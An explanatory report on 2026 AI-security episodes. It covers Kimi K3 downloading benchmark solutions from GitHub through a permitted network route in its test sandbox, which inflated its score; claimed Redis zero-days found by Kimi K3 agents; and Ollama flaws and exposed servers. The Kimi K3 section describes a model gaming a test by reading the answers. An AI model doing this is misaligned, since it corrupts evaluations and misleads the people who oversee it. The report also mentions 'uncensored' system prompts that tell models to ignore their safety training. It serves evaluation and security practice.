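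| Inspect's "local" option | No sandbox, so commands have whatever access the tester's machine has |

A tester who writes a Compose file can easily give the model internet access by accident. The tester's file replaces the one that Inspect generates, including the line that turns the network off, so a tester who writes a file only to limit memory use may leave that line out. The model then has internet access because that is Docker Compose's default, not AISI's, and the documentation warns about it. On METR's Kubernetes installation, the same omission leaves the model without internet access. "The default" is therefore ambiguous unless Frontier also says which provider and which file it used.

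Under the CVE Program's rules, the surprising effect of replacing the file would be a reason to treat it as a vulnerability, and clear documentation would be a reason not to. Given the current documentation, a request for a CVE would probably fail. But AISI may have changed the page since August, so a tester could have read different wording then.

Callahan also reports that Frontier wants Inspect to isolate models unless a tester chooses otherwise. The generated Docker configuration already does this. Frontier would have a stronger case if it asked AISI to keep the network off when a tester supplies a file that doesn't mention network settings. AISI could reply that many cybersecurity tests need a network between several machines, and that silently changing Docker's normal behaviour would confuse people who know it.

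Frontier found a short list of permitted sites. Docker usually either blocks the whole internet or allows outbound connections generally, so somebody must have added the list. It could have come from Frontier's own firewall, its sandbox provider, or files that came with the benchmark.

If the network configuration came with the benchmark, both organisations could be giving honest accounts. Inspect automatically uses a Compose file it finds in a task's folder, so a tester who downloads a benchmark and changes nothing will run it with the network settings that came with it. The tester could reasonably call those settings the default, and AISI could reasonably say they are not Inspect's default. This is only a possibility, and a Compose file would need additional software to filter connections by site name. Frontier could settle the matter by publishing its configuration files, the version of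 Inspect it used and the name of the provider.

The present evidence favors AISI's position. The simplest check for a product defect is to repeat the test on a fresh installation. With the generated Docker configuration, that installation would have no network, so the result should not recur. Singer's statement that Frontier "found a leak in the sandbox" is accurate about the sandbox Frontier was running, but it doesn't establish a defect in the software that AISI distributes.

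### Correcting a contaminated score

An invented example shows how much a leak of this kind can affect a result. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks and passes 22. The testers then read its command history and find that it got 6 of those passes by opening the solutions. They have three ways to calculate the score without running anything again:

| Treatment of the 6 tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
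| Keep them as passes | 22 ÷ 40 | 55% |
| Count them as failures | 16 ÷ 40 | 40% |
| Discard them | 16 ÷ 34 | 47% |

If the testers have found every affected task, a clean run would have given a score between 40 and 55 per cent, apart from chance variation. The score would have been 40 per cent if the model could have solved none of the six tasks unaided, and 55 per cent if it could have solved all of them.

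Discarding the six tasks assumes that the model would have passed them at the same rate as the other 34. That is doubtful if the model looked for solutions only after it got stuck, because the six tasks would be harder than average and 47 per cent would be too high. The assumption is more plausible if the model examined its network at the start of every task. The command history should show which of these happened.

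A better correction is to close the connection and rerun the six tasks. If the model then solved two of them and its other results stayed the same, the score would be 18 out of 40, or 45 per cent. Rerunning all 40 tasks is preferable because every result would then come from the same conditions.

The correction is worth making even though, with only 40 tasks, chance alone could move a score near 45 per cent by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Adding tasks would reduce the chance error, but it wouldn't stop reading the answers from raising the score.

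Even with the network closed, a model may be able to reproduce some of the solutions, because they were in a public repository and it may have seen them during training. Testers can reduce this contamination by adding new tasks whose solutions nobody has published.

Testers also need to check every task in the whole history for downloads, because Inspect gives each task its own sandbox and files that a model downloads in one task do not carry over to the next. They should not assume that one download contaminated the entire run or that the first one they find was the only one. Frontier recommends examining the commands and network traffic rather than relying on the final score.

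Other models' scores may also need correcting. If earlier models had the same command-line access and allowlist, some may have read the solutions without anyone noticing. Correcting only Kimi K3's score would then make it look worse than models whose scores were still inflated. A useful correction would give the recorded and corrected scores, the number of affected tasks and the network settings, so that anyone who has copied the old score into a comparison can replace it.

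### "Escaped" in the headlines

Many headlines described the incident as an escape. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* is typical, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) suggests that the model avoided the test altogether. The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Engadget explains that there was no zero-day and that Kimi K3 did not hack a third party.

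In computer security, a sandbox escape usually means that code inside the sandbox manages to run on the host machine. Nothing in Frontier's account suggests that this happened. Kimi K3 fetched files over a permitted connection and read them inside the sandbox. The model "escaped" only in the looser sense that it reached something its testers had meant to keep out of reach, and readers are unlikely to take the word that way when the same week's news includes models that broke into companies.

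Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, also wrote that AISI operated the test environment. Other accounts agree that Frontier ran the test using AISI's free software. The error makes a start-up's configuration problem look like a containment failure at a government laboratory. Paganini's title is less misleading, but "a GitHub misconfiguration" could suggest that GitHub had something to fix. Ticong's title, in which Kimi K3 reaches GitHub and exposes a gap in the sandbox, is closest to the finding.

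Lists of incidents can blur the same distinction. Paganini reports that Felony Bench, a website that tallies models leaving their test environments, added Moonshot to a list that already included OpenAI and Anthropic. A total on such a list counts the download of a public repository together with intrusions into other companies' systems.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) classifies the case as a hazard, because the behaviour could lead to security breaches or unauthorised access to data but the news report described no actual harm. The classification is sensible, even though the monitor's title and AI-generated summary describe an escape. But readers can't tell from it whether a product was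 defective, since a zero-day that nobody has exploited could also be a hazard.

### Who has to act

The finding is a test artifact, so AISI doesn't need to write an emergency patch for Inspect. Frontier needs to tighten its network rule and correct the score. Other testers need to check whether their sandboxes can reach GitHub, which they can do by trying a few sites from inside before a test begins. The benchmark's maintainers could also move the solutions out of the public repository, but that would make the solutions harder for outside researchers to check.

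According to AISI's documentation, turning off the container's network affects only processes inside the container. Custom tools that run as part of the evaluation program can still use the internet, and so can Inspect's web search tool.

The behaviour could cause harm even if the result is a test artifact. It may recur wherever an operator gives Kimi K3, or probably any capable model, a command line and a similar opening. Programming assistants often need to download packages, so an allowlist that includes GitHub is probably not unusual. In a company, the files the model could reach might include another team's private code or a settings file with a password in it, and it would not need a vulnerability to read them.

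Operators can reduce this risk by blocking all connections except those a task requires. They can also keep approved packages on an internal server, so the model never needs to contact GitHub. That server also needs to be patched promptly, as the Artifactory flaws showed.

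## The claim that Kimi K3 found 19 zero-days in Redis

Two weeks before Frontier Security published its finding, researchers made a much larger claim about Kimi K3. In the week of 20 July 2026, Chaofan Shou, co-founder of Fuzzland, wrote on X that agents running the model had found 19 zero-days in Redis in an hour and a half. Redis is a widely used database that keeps data in memory so that websites and AI applications can fetch it quickly. The company that maintains it is also called Redis.

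Redis has confirmed three flaws from the published material and says other researchers had already reported all three. When it replied, it had not seen a complete list or technical details for the other 16.

### From the post to Redis's reply

IBTimes UK's *Kimi K3 Beat Claude at Coding, Now It's Allegedly Writing Zero-Day Exploits* quotes the posts. The first was about a single exploit: "All it took was 27min with 32 agents". Shou linked to working exploit code on GitHub and published his prompt, which told the model to use up to 64 subagents and described the work as authorised testing. By his account, the agents downloaded the Redis source code, wrote fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes), studied the crashes in a debugger and wrote the exploit. The figure of 19 came later and referred to "latest Redis 8.8.0".

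Redis released seven updates on 23 July. The Stack reported that by the next day the researchers were claiming they could also break 8.8.1, the newest of the seven. Curtis Means (2026) responded for Redis in *Security update* on 27 July, saying that the company had learned of the work from X and had received no report from the people behind the posts. He said the published material showed three distinct issues, all of which other people had already reported to Redis's bug bounty programme.

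All three are memory errors in code that loads saved data:

- The Streams flaw is in Redis itself, in a feature that works like a message queue.
- The TDigest flaw is in RedisBloom, a module that comes with Redis 8, in a feature that estimates percentiles.
- The TopK flaw is also in RedisBloom, in a feature that tracks the most frequent items.

The Hacker News' *Kimi K3 Agents Found Redis Zero-Days and Built RCE Exploit, Researchers Say* (2026) lists what each Redis update fixed. Versions 6.2.23, 7.2.15 and 7.4.10 fixed the Streams flaw. Versions 8.2.8, 8.4.5 and 8.6.5 fixed both the Streams and TDigest flaws. Version 8.8.1 fixed only the TDigest flaw, because 8.8.0 already had the protection for Streams.

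None of the seven fixed TopK. Redis fixed it first in its commercial software and cloud service. Open-source users had to wait for version 8.8.2 and its counterparts on older branches, which Releasebot's *Redis Open Source Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates to 17 August. The release notes describe the TopK error in slightly different words from Means, but it is probably the same one.

### Who knew first

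Means does not name the earlier reporters or say when they wrote to Redis. Other records fill in part of the answer.

The evidence is strongest for the Streams flaw. The May release notes for the 8.8 release candidate (Redis, 2026) list a fix for a memory error that closely matches it. Redis classed the fix as an ordinary bug fix rather than a security fix. So the company probably knew about the error two months before the posts, although it may not have recognised how serious it was.

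Valkey, a separate project that began in 2024 as a copy of Redis's code, had the same flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63639* (2026) dates its identifier to 17 July, so somebody had probably told Valkey about the flaw before Shou posted anything.

The evidence for TopK is weaker. Redis's fix carries the internal ticket number MOD-15410, and Redis had already closed ticket MOD-15418 in May. If Redis numbers its tickets in order, it had opened the TopK ticket by then. For TDigest, the only evidence of an earlier report is Redis's own statement, though The Hacker News found that someone else had published an exploit for the same error.

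The exploit still worked on other supported versions in July because Redis's May fix for Streams had not reached them. Redis listed a relevant change in its June notes for version 8.6.4, but The Hacker News read that version's source code and found that the check was missing. Two of the other targets, 6.2.22 and 7.4.9, were the security updates that Redis had told users to install in May.

This gap makes it harder to judge what Kimi K3 achieved. Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber*, a company blog post, points out that the agents may have noticed the mismatch between the notes and the code, or may have found the flaw without that help. Spotting an incomplete fix is useful, but it is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look.

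### Access, severity and CVEs

An attacker needs an account that can run RESTORE, the command that loads saved data. The published exploits for Streams and TDigest also use EVAL, which runs scripts on the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-66373* (2026), a copy of the official record for the Streams flaw, calls access to RESTORE "unusual". Such access may be unusual at large companies that give each application a restricted account, but Redis's default account can run every command, and if the operator never creates other accounts, so can every client that connects. If the operator has also set no password and exposed the server to the internet, an outsider doesn't need a stolen login. Redis would still have to fix the memory error, and the operator would also have to correct the misconfiguration.

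Operators who could not upgrade immediately could remove access to RESTORE from accounts that didn't need it. According to The Hacker News, this blocks the Streams and TDigest exploits. It would probably help with TopK too, since that flaw is in the same kind of loading code.

Redis gave no CVE numbers in its notes for the July releases. MITRE published CVE-2026-66373 for the Streams flaw on 25 July and attributed it to an incomplete fix for CVE-2026-25243, one of the flaws Redis had patched in May. Redis's release notes still list no CVE for TDigest or TopK. The company did give a CVE number to another RedisBloom flaw it fixed in August, so its practice is inconsistent.

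The Streams CVE is also a poor guide to upgrading. It lists 8.8.0 as the fixed version, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated this in its advisory. A scanner that relies on that version number will flag 7.4.10 as vulnerable, even though Redis has patched it. An operator who upgrades only to 8.8.0 will fix the Streams flaw but still have the other two.

MITRE scored the flaw 7.5, and the Valkey record gives 8.8. The scores differ only in the assumed difficulty of the attack. The researchers report that their code succeeded in every attempt on three versions (10 of 10, 5 of 5 and 25 of 25), according to @IT's *RedisのRCE脆弱性、PoC公開で危険度増す 修正済み脆弱性の“抜け穴”が判明* (2026), a Japanese trade report. If others can repeat those results, the higher score is more realistic for an attacker with the necessary permissions.

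### Were they zero-days?

| Flaw | Did Redis know before the posts? | When could open-source users get a fix? | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | Yes, probably since May | May for 8.8; 23 July for older branches | CVE-2026-66373 |
| TDigest | Yes, according to Redis | 23 July | None in Redis's notes |
| TopK | Yes, according to Redis | 17 August | None in Redis's notes |
| The other 16 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

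Redis says it already knew about all three flaws, which would mean none was a zero-day in the strict sense. If the term covers any flaw that still has no fix, the TDigest and TopK flaws qualify, as does the Streams flaw on the older branches. There is no sign that attackers used any of them before a patch existed. As of 24 July, The Hacker News had found no reports of attacks in Redis's release notes or the researchers' repositories.

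The other 16 are zero-days only in a loose sense, because no maintainer has confirmed them. The number of unconfirmed flaws may be 17, because Shou said that all 19 were in Redis 8.8.0, and the Streams flaw was not in that version, so it may not be one of the 19.

Redis's reply doesn't refute the larger number. Version 8.8.2 contained ten security fixes, and several concerned malformed data of the kind the agents had been producing. Some of these fixes may match unpublished findings, but nobody can check without a list of those findings. An earlier report of a flaw doesn't prove that the agents failed to find it independently, but it does mean that calling the flaw unknown was wrong.

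### From a crash to a confirmed vulnerability

A fuzzer can produce hundreds of crashes in an afternoon, and most of them turn out not to be vulnerabilities. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes how Valkey's maintainers sort such findings. That account and the Redis case show that findings need to be sorted before a count like 19 means much.

1. **Reproduction.** Someone other than the finder has to get the same crash. Valkey asks reporters to include a test that triggers it on the version they are reporting.

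2. **Removal of duplicates.** One missing check can cause dozens of crashes that look different, and a single repair will end them all. Different people also find the same bug. In one two-week period, three researchers who did not know about each other sent Valkey the same error in its script debugger.

3. **Reachability.** The crash has to be possible in a normal installation. Fuzzers often test one internal function through a small program called a harness, which passes input straight to the function. Suppose the harness supplies a negative length and the function crashes. If the real server rejects negative lengths before it ever calls the function, no client can cause that crash. It is a test artifact and drops out here, although a careful maintainer may still add a second check.

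4. **Security impact.** The attacker has to gain something that their access did not already allow. Valkey no longer issues advisories for bugs that only let a logged-in user crash the server. A user who can run scripts could hang it anyway with an endless loop. If the bug reveals memory belonging to another user, Valkey does issue one.

5. **The maintainer's confirmation.** The maintainer establishes which versions are affected, whether an earlier report exists and how severe the flaw is. This can change the result considerably. For CVE-2026-81934, a different Redis flaw, the first public record had a score of 9.8. Lakhani (2026), in *Security Advisory*, put it at 7.5 under CVSS 4.0, partly because the attacker has to log in.

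The three published Redis flaws easily pass the reachability test. According to @IT, the researchers say their code for 7.4.9 and 8.6.4 works on the official standard images without debugging features enabled. Redis then confirmed the flaws and found they were duplicates. For the remaining 16, the public doesn't know whether the agents had exploits, crashes in the real server, crashes in a harness or only suspicious lines of code.

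Valkey runs AI audits of its own code in which models do much of this sorting. One model proposes bugs, and a second tries to refute each one and reproduce those that survive. A human looks at a candidate only when it comes with a test that reliably causes a crash. Olson and colleagues say that candidates typically fail at the verification stage, because the first model misread the code or the effect was too minor. The audits have still found 34 real bugs in Valkey and its modules, so a model's unverified findings can be worth pursuing, though they shouldn't be counted until they are verified.

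### What the tests of Kimi K3 add

On 23 July, the day Redis released its updates, the British and American governments' AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into an attack. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41. The strongest models did so on an average of 20.

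Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A model can score that much without running its own code because the benchmark also gives credit for earlier steps, such as reproducing a crash.

At first sight this is hard to square with a working Redis exploit in 27 minutes. With no successes in 41 attempts, the model's true success rate on tasks like these is unlikely to exceed about 7 per cent. But the tasks differ from the Redis work in ways that matter:

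- ExploitBench starts with a known flaw, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find new ones. Most of Shou's claim is about finding them.
- Chrome's developers have spent years making V8 hard to exploit. The Redis attacker begins with a login and permission to run scripts on the server, which is a much better starting position.
- Shou used 32 agents and chose the target himself. The public record does not show how much he or his colleagues helped along the way.

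The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Redis claim, but it does contradict another of Shou's remarks, that Kimi K3 was "the first llm that is capable and willing to write an exploit". Kimi K3 was unusual mainly in its willingness. Other models were more capable, though the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure this.

A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, is more relevant because it includes open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real software. Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution, and Irregular could not confirm a security impact from the model's work. Irregular did find that the model was good at adapting public exploit techniques and at completing an attack once it had partial access. Those strengths would fit with Kimi K3 having built its Streams exploit from a half-finished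 public fix, but they are only weak evidence because Irregular tested different targets.

An independent team could test the claim directly, because Shou published the prompt, version 8.8.0 is still available, and anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3's weights. The team could repeat the search several times and put every result through the five steps. It would have to cut off the model's internet access, since the Redis fixes are now public and Kimi K3 copied answers from GitHub in another test.

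### Exploit code at once, or weights held back

Shou's group released exploit code before Redis had fixed the versions that the code worked on. The early release may well have helped users of Redis's older branches by getting them updates sooner. Redis had probably known about the Streams error since May without protecting those branches, and Means says that the company "expedited" two of the fixes after the posts.

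They also carried the risk, because anyone could download code aimed at the TopK flaw in 8.8.1 for more than three weeks before an open-source fix came out. People who get Redis through their operating system waited longer. Red Hat's *Bug 2506985 (CVE-2026-66373)* (2026) shows that the first repaired packages for its Linux versions came out on 8 September, almost seven weeks after Redis's own release, and that others followed until 22 September. Valkey's users faced a published attack on code that their database shares with Redis, and Valkey's CVE did not come out until 18 August.

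A private report with a deadline, such as the usual 90 days, would have put pressure on Redis without giving attackers a finished tool. Redis could also have told the researchers that their findings were duplicates, which would have made the public claim about zero-days more accurate.

By contrast, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, opened a disclosure site in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software. The same day, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model, and open-source maintainers could ask for a scan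 of their code.

This is more considerate towards maintainers than publishing exploits, but the total needs the same caution as Shou's 19 because it is the company's own count and Axios does not report how many of the flaws maintainers have confirmed.

Two weeks is also much shorter than the time it takes to repair software. Z.ai described the delay as a period for testing and strengthening its safety controls, not as a deadline for patches. If a flaw found by GLM-5.3 is still unpatched when the weights are released, anyone who downloads them may be able to find it again. Z.ai acknowledges that it will not be able to control how people use or modify the model after release. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work and can later withdraw that access, which a company cannot do once it has released its weights.

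*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, a substantial increase from the 24.4 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. It also reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still due. The article gives no security score for Flash, so the effect of that release is unclear.

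### The volume of reports

Maintainers have to spend time on every claimed flaw, whether or not it is real. Valkey published five security advisories from its start in March 2024 to the end of 2025, and seven in the first eight months of 2026, along with almost three dozen related fixes. A handful of people have to reproduce and assess each report, write the fix and release it for every supported version. Olson and colleagues say a report costs almost nothing to produce. They also quote Jeremy Stanley, who works on vulnerability management for the cloud software project OpenStack, on a "seemingly unending deluge of reports", and note that maintainers of the Linux kernel and HAProxy also see duplicate reports.

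Valkey stopped issuing advisories for minor crashes partly in response to this load. That change makes the 2026 rise in advisories more striking, because fewer kinds of bugs qualified for one.

The maintainers want people to send a test that reproduces the bug and, if possible, a proposed fix. They have also begun using AI to copy fixes into older versions, with a human checking the result. Redis's Streams fix had gone missing at that stage.

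## Ollama's software flaws and its exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Its inference server has no built-in login, but by default it accepts requests only from software on the same machine. An operator can share the server with colleagues by changing one setting, but then anyone who can reach the machine over the network can use the server.

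In April and May 2026, researchers disclosed several defects in Ollama that only its maintainers could fix. Separate surveys had counted well over 100,000 Ollama servers that their operators had opened to the internet. Some news reports merged the two problems and treated every open server as vulnerable.

### A model file with a false size

Ollama's best-known defect is CVE-2026-7482, which the security company Cyera found and nicknamed "Bleeding Llama". It affects the code that loads GGUF files, a common format for models. A GGUF file stores the model's weights in blocks called tensors and records the size of each block. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not check the recorded size against the data in the file.

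The missing check matters when Ollama converts a model from one number format to another. If a file lists a tensor as holding a million numbers when it holds only ten, Ollama reads the ten, continues into whatever lies next to them in the server's memory, and copies all of it into the new model file. An attacker can then collect that file because Ollama can also upload models to other servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record, lists API keys and other users' conversations among the data that could leak. The attack requires only a false size in the file, not code that runs on loading, which some other model formats allow.

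The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.1 (critical) under CVSS 3.1 and 8.8 (high) under CVSS 4.0. The 9.1 score is based on an attacker who can reach the server over a network. On a standard installation, the attacker would already have to be on the same machine, which would lower the CVSS 3.1 score to 7.7.

The 9.1 score also depends on a high rating for damage to availability, without which it would be 7.5. That rating is debatable because the attack doesn't crash the server, according to the independent security bulletin *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). The bulletin also reports that the attack leaves no errors in the server's logs, so a clean log is not evidence that nobody read the memory. The operator of an old server that strangers could reach should upgrade it and replace the keys it held.

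### A fix without an announcement

Dor Attias of Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. Ollama quickly fixed it, releasing version 0.17.1 about three weeks later. But the release notes list new model support, lower memory use and web search, with nothing about a security fix. The notes appear in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a page from Iron Bank, the US military's software repository.

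According to *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, a summary by the security company Indusface, Ollama asked Attias to request a CVE himself. On 26 February he warned Ollama that operators would remain exposed if it did not flag the release as a security update. He applied to MITRE on 2 March and wrote again on 26 March, but got no answer. On 26 April he turned to Echo, another CVE Numbering Authority, which assigned the identifier two days later. The official record has slightly different dates, with the identifier reserved on 30 April and published on 4 May, almost ten weeks after the fix became available.

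The CVE Program's current rules allow bypassing an authority that does not respond within 72 hours, but only for a flaw that is already public. An unannounced fix in public code is an awkward case because anyone can read the change, but few people know that it concerns security.

Until May, scanners that rely on CVEs could not flag an old copy of Ollama for this flaw, and the release notes gave operators no reason to update quickly. In *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, a post from the security company Mondoo, Hartmann (2026) points out that operators who checked either CVE databases or release notes would have missed the flaw.

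Once Echo published the record, other databases could use it. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) links the record to entries in GitHub's and the Go language's databases and lists the affected versions in a form that scanners can read. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* adds the company's own severity rating, "Important".

An attacker could have found the flaw without any of these databases, because Ollama's code is public and an experienced reader could infer the missing check from the change's title, "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid". Maintainers sometimes keep a fix quiet so that users can upgrade before attackers notice it. That can work for a few days if users upgrade automatically, but it works badly when operators have to upgrade their servers by hand, because they don't know the upgrade is urgent.

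The lack of an announcement may also have misled the CERT Coordination Center. Jeremy Brown, a researcher working with AI tools, found a very similar memory leak, and the center notified Ollama on 9 February. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on 22 April, states that it could not reach Ollama and that "a patch is not yet available". Ollama had released version 0.17.1 eight weeks earlier, with the kind of size check that the center was recommending.

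Brown's finding has its own identifier, CVE-2026-5757. It is probably at least partly the same error as Cyera's flaw, though NewMaxx notes that nobody has confirmed this. CERT/CC's description of Brown's finding also includes writing to memory, which the record for Cyera's flaw does not mention. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, so a scanner that checks only for the listed version will miss the flaw in every other version.

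### The Windows updater

Ollama's Windows app looks for new versions in the background and installs them without asking. Bartłomiej Dmitruk, co-founder of the security company Striga, found two flaws in this process:

- CVE-2026-42248: the app should check a download's digital signature, which proves who made it. The Windows version has a function for this, but the function always reports success. The Mac version checks properly.
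- CVE-2026-42249: the app uses text from the update server's reply to decide where to save the download. A malicious reply can place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login.

Both flaws are defects in the product, and a standard installation has them. Keeping the inference server private doesn't help, because the app itself connects to the update server. Version 0.17.1, which fixed the memory leak, still had both.

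An attacker has to control the reply that the app receives. In Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, Dmitruk explains that someone who intercepts the connection also needs a forged certificate. The alternatives are to break into Ollama's update servers or to have some access to the victim's computer already. The score of 7.7 in NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail* is also based on a difficult attack. Hartmann's suggestion that a hostile hotel or conference network is enough therefore probably makes the attack sound too easy.

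Striga reported the flaws on 27 January. It got no reply from Ollama's official security address, and a maintainer contacted at a personal address acknowledged the message but did not write again. After five weeks CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, took over. It published an advisory covering both flaws, *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), on 29 April, 92 days after the first report, when there was still no patch.

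The maintainers had not told the Polish team which versions were vulnerable, so the advisory lists the versions the team had confirmed, from 0.12.10 to 0.17.5, and warns that others might also be vulnerable. Dmitruk then found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0. A scanner that treated the advisory's range as complete would have missed the vulnerability in the newest versions.

Ollama's developers added a fix to the public code on 11 May, twelve days after the advisory. The app now checks that Ollama signed the download and refuses to save it outside the proper folder. A third-party software listing, lazycat.cloud, dates a preliminary version of release 0.23.3 with this change to 12 May. The notes for 0.23.3 describe the change as "app: harden update flows" and do not mention either CVE. NVD's entry, last changed on 17 June, still gives no fixed version.

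Ollama had reached version 0.40.15 by 6 November, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes*, so users who keep the program up to date have the repaired updater. However, the notes for version 0.17.4 warn that copies of 0.17.1 will not update automatically and that users must download the program again. Someone who installed 0.17.1 to fix the memory leak and then relied on automatic updates may still have the vulnerable updater.

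| Flaw | Reported to Ollama | Fix released | CVE published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (CVE-2026-7482) | 2 February 2026 | Late February, in 0.17.1 | 4 May |
| Similar leak (CVE-2026-5757) | 9 February 2026 | Unconfirmed, possibly in 0.17.1 | 22 April |
| Windows updater (CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249) | 27 January 2026 | In 0.23.3, after 11 May | 29 April |

### Publishing before the patch

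The updater flaws were zero-days only in the sense that they had no fix when the advisory appeared, because Ollama had known about them for three months. Ollama's long silence is the main argument for publication. The Hacker News reports that a 90-day disclosure period had run out and that Striga had tried two addresses before CERT Polska became involved.

The public warning also gave users a reason to turn off automatic downloads, which they would not otherwise have known to do. The app has had a setting for this since version 0.17.1, and the vulnerable code never runs when downloads are off.

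Waiting longer might not have produced a patch either. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, told Ollama in May 2025 about a flaw that lets a stranger crash the server. It followed up in July and said in September that it planned to publish. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) came out the following July, more than 13 months after the report, and its only advice was to restrict access to the product. The "0Day" in its title has the same loose meaning.

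The argument against publishing is that it gave attackers a description of the flaw without protecting users who never read advisories. Automatic updates are on by default, and many desktop users will not have heard of CERT Polska. Even users who follow the workaround and turn off automatic downloads will not receive the eventual fix unless they remember to install it.

Publishing the flaws was probably right. The attack is hard to carry out at scale, users who heard about it had a simple defence, and Ollama repaired the flaws within two weeks of publication, after three months of no visible action. Publicity probably caused the repair, though the timing doesn't prove it. The amount of detail is more questionable. CERT Polska could have told people to turn off automatic downloads without naming the Startup folder or explaining how a reply could reach it, and added those details once a patch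 was out. However, the code was public, and a competent attacker who knew that the updater was unsafe would have found the faulty function quickly.

### What an internet scan can establish

The most detailed survey of open Ollama servers comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, an internet-scanning company. They scanned repeatedly over 293 days and recorded what each server returned about its models and settings. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

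The total of 175,108 servers is cumulative, so they weren't necessarily all open at once. The scans detected 36 per cent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, as is usual in such scans, a home computer whose address changes could be counted several times.

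Some servers return their system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The researchers found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training. That is about 0.1 per cent of all hosts, but the true share could be much higher because the scan captured only the prompts that servers disclosed. An operator can also remove a model's refusals by changing its weights, which leaves no trace in the prompt. An "uncensored" prompt is an operator's deliberate choice, and there is no patch for it. Its presence doesn't show that anyone used the model to cause harm.

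SentinelLABS found that over 48 per cent of hosts advertised "tool-calling", and takes this as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach other systems. In Ollama, however, a model with this capability only writes a request to use a tool, and the program that sent the prompt has to carry it out. A stranger who prompts an open server would normally have to run the tool on their own machine. The figure is therefore better evidence of which models people download than of what they have connected to those models.

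A scan can establish that a server accepts requests from anyone and, if the scan includes a version query, which version of Ollama the server reports. It is harder to tell from outside whether an attack would work, because a proxy in front of the server might allow chat requests but block the functions needed to exploit the memory leak. The only sure test is to try the attack, which researchers are not allowed to do on other people's machines. They also can't easily warn the owners, since between 16 and 19 per cent of the hosts had neither a clear network type nor a named operator.

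Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives a larger estimate of about 300,000 "internet-facing instances", which is a count of exposed servers. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* describes roughly 300,000 deployments as prone to the theft, and The Hacker News wrote that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers globally". Both articles came out more than two months after the fix, and any exposed server whose operator had upgraded by then no longer had the flaw.

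The number of vulnerable servers depends on how many were both open and out of date:

| Who can reach the server | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Only software on the same machine | That software could read the server's memory | Neither problem |
| Anyone on the internet, without a login | Strangers can read the memory and use the models | Strangers can still use the models and upload their own |

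The SentinelLABS scans appear to have run from March to December 2025, before the fix existed, so most of the servers they found were probably vulnerable at the time. The survey can't show how many remained vulnerable after the fix was released.

Upgrading Ollama doesn't restrict who can reach an exposed server. Strangers can still use it to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, and they will be able to exploit the next defect in Ollama too. To keep them out, the operator has to make the server private again or put a proxy with a login in front of it.

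### Whose fault is the missing login?

An operator who opens a standard installation to the internet without adding a login has misconfigured it. Ollama's default setting is safe, so "insecure default" is the wrong label. Some operators open the server less knowingly, for example by forwarding a port from a Docker container, but they still made the change themselves.

The lack of a login is a separate issue, because Ollama has no such feature for operators to switch on. This design choice is reasonable for a program that serves one person on one computer, where a password would only get in the way of other local software, but it is much harder to defend for a shared server. Ollama documents the setting that opens the server to a network, and tens of thousands of operators have evidently used it without adding protection. The maintainers could require a password only when somebody opens the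 server to other machines.

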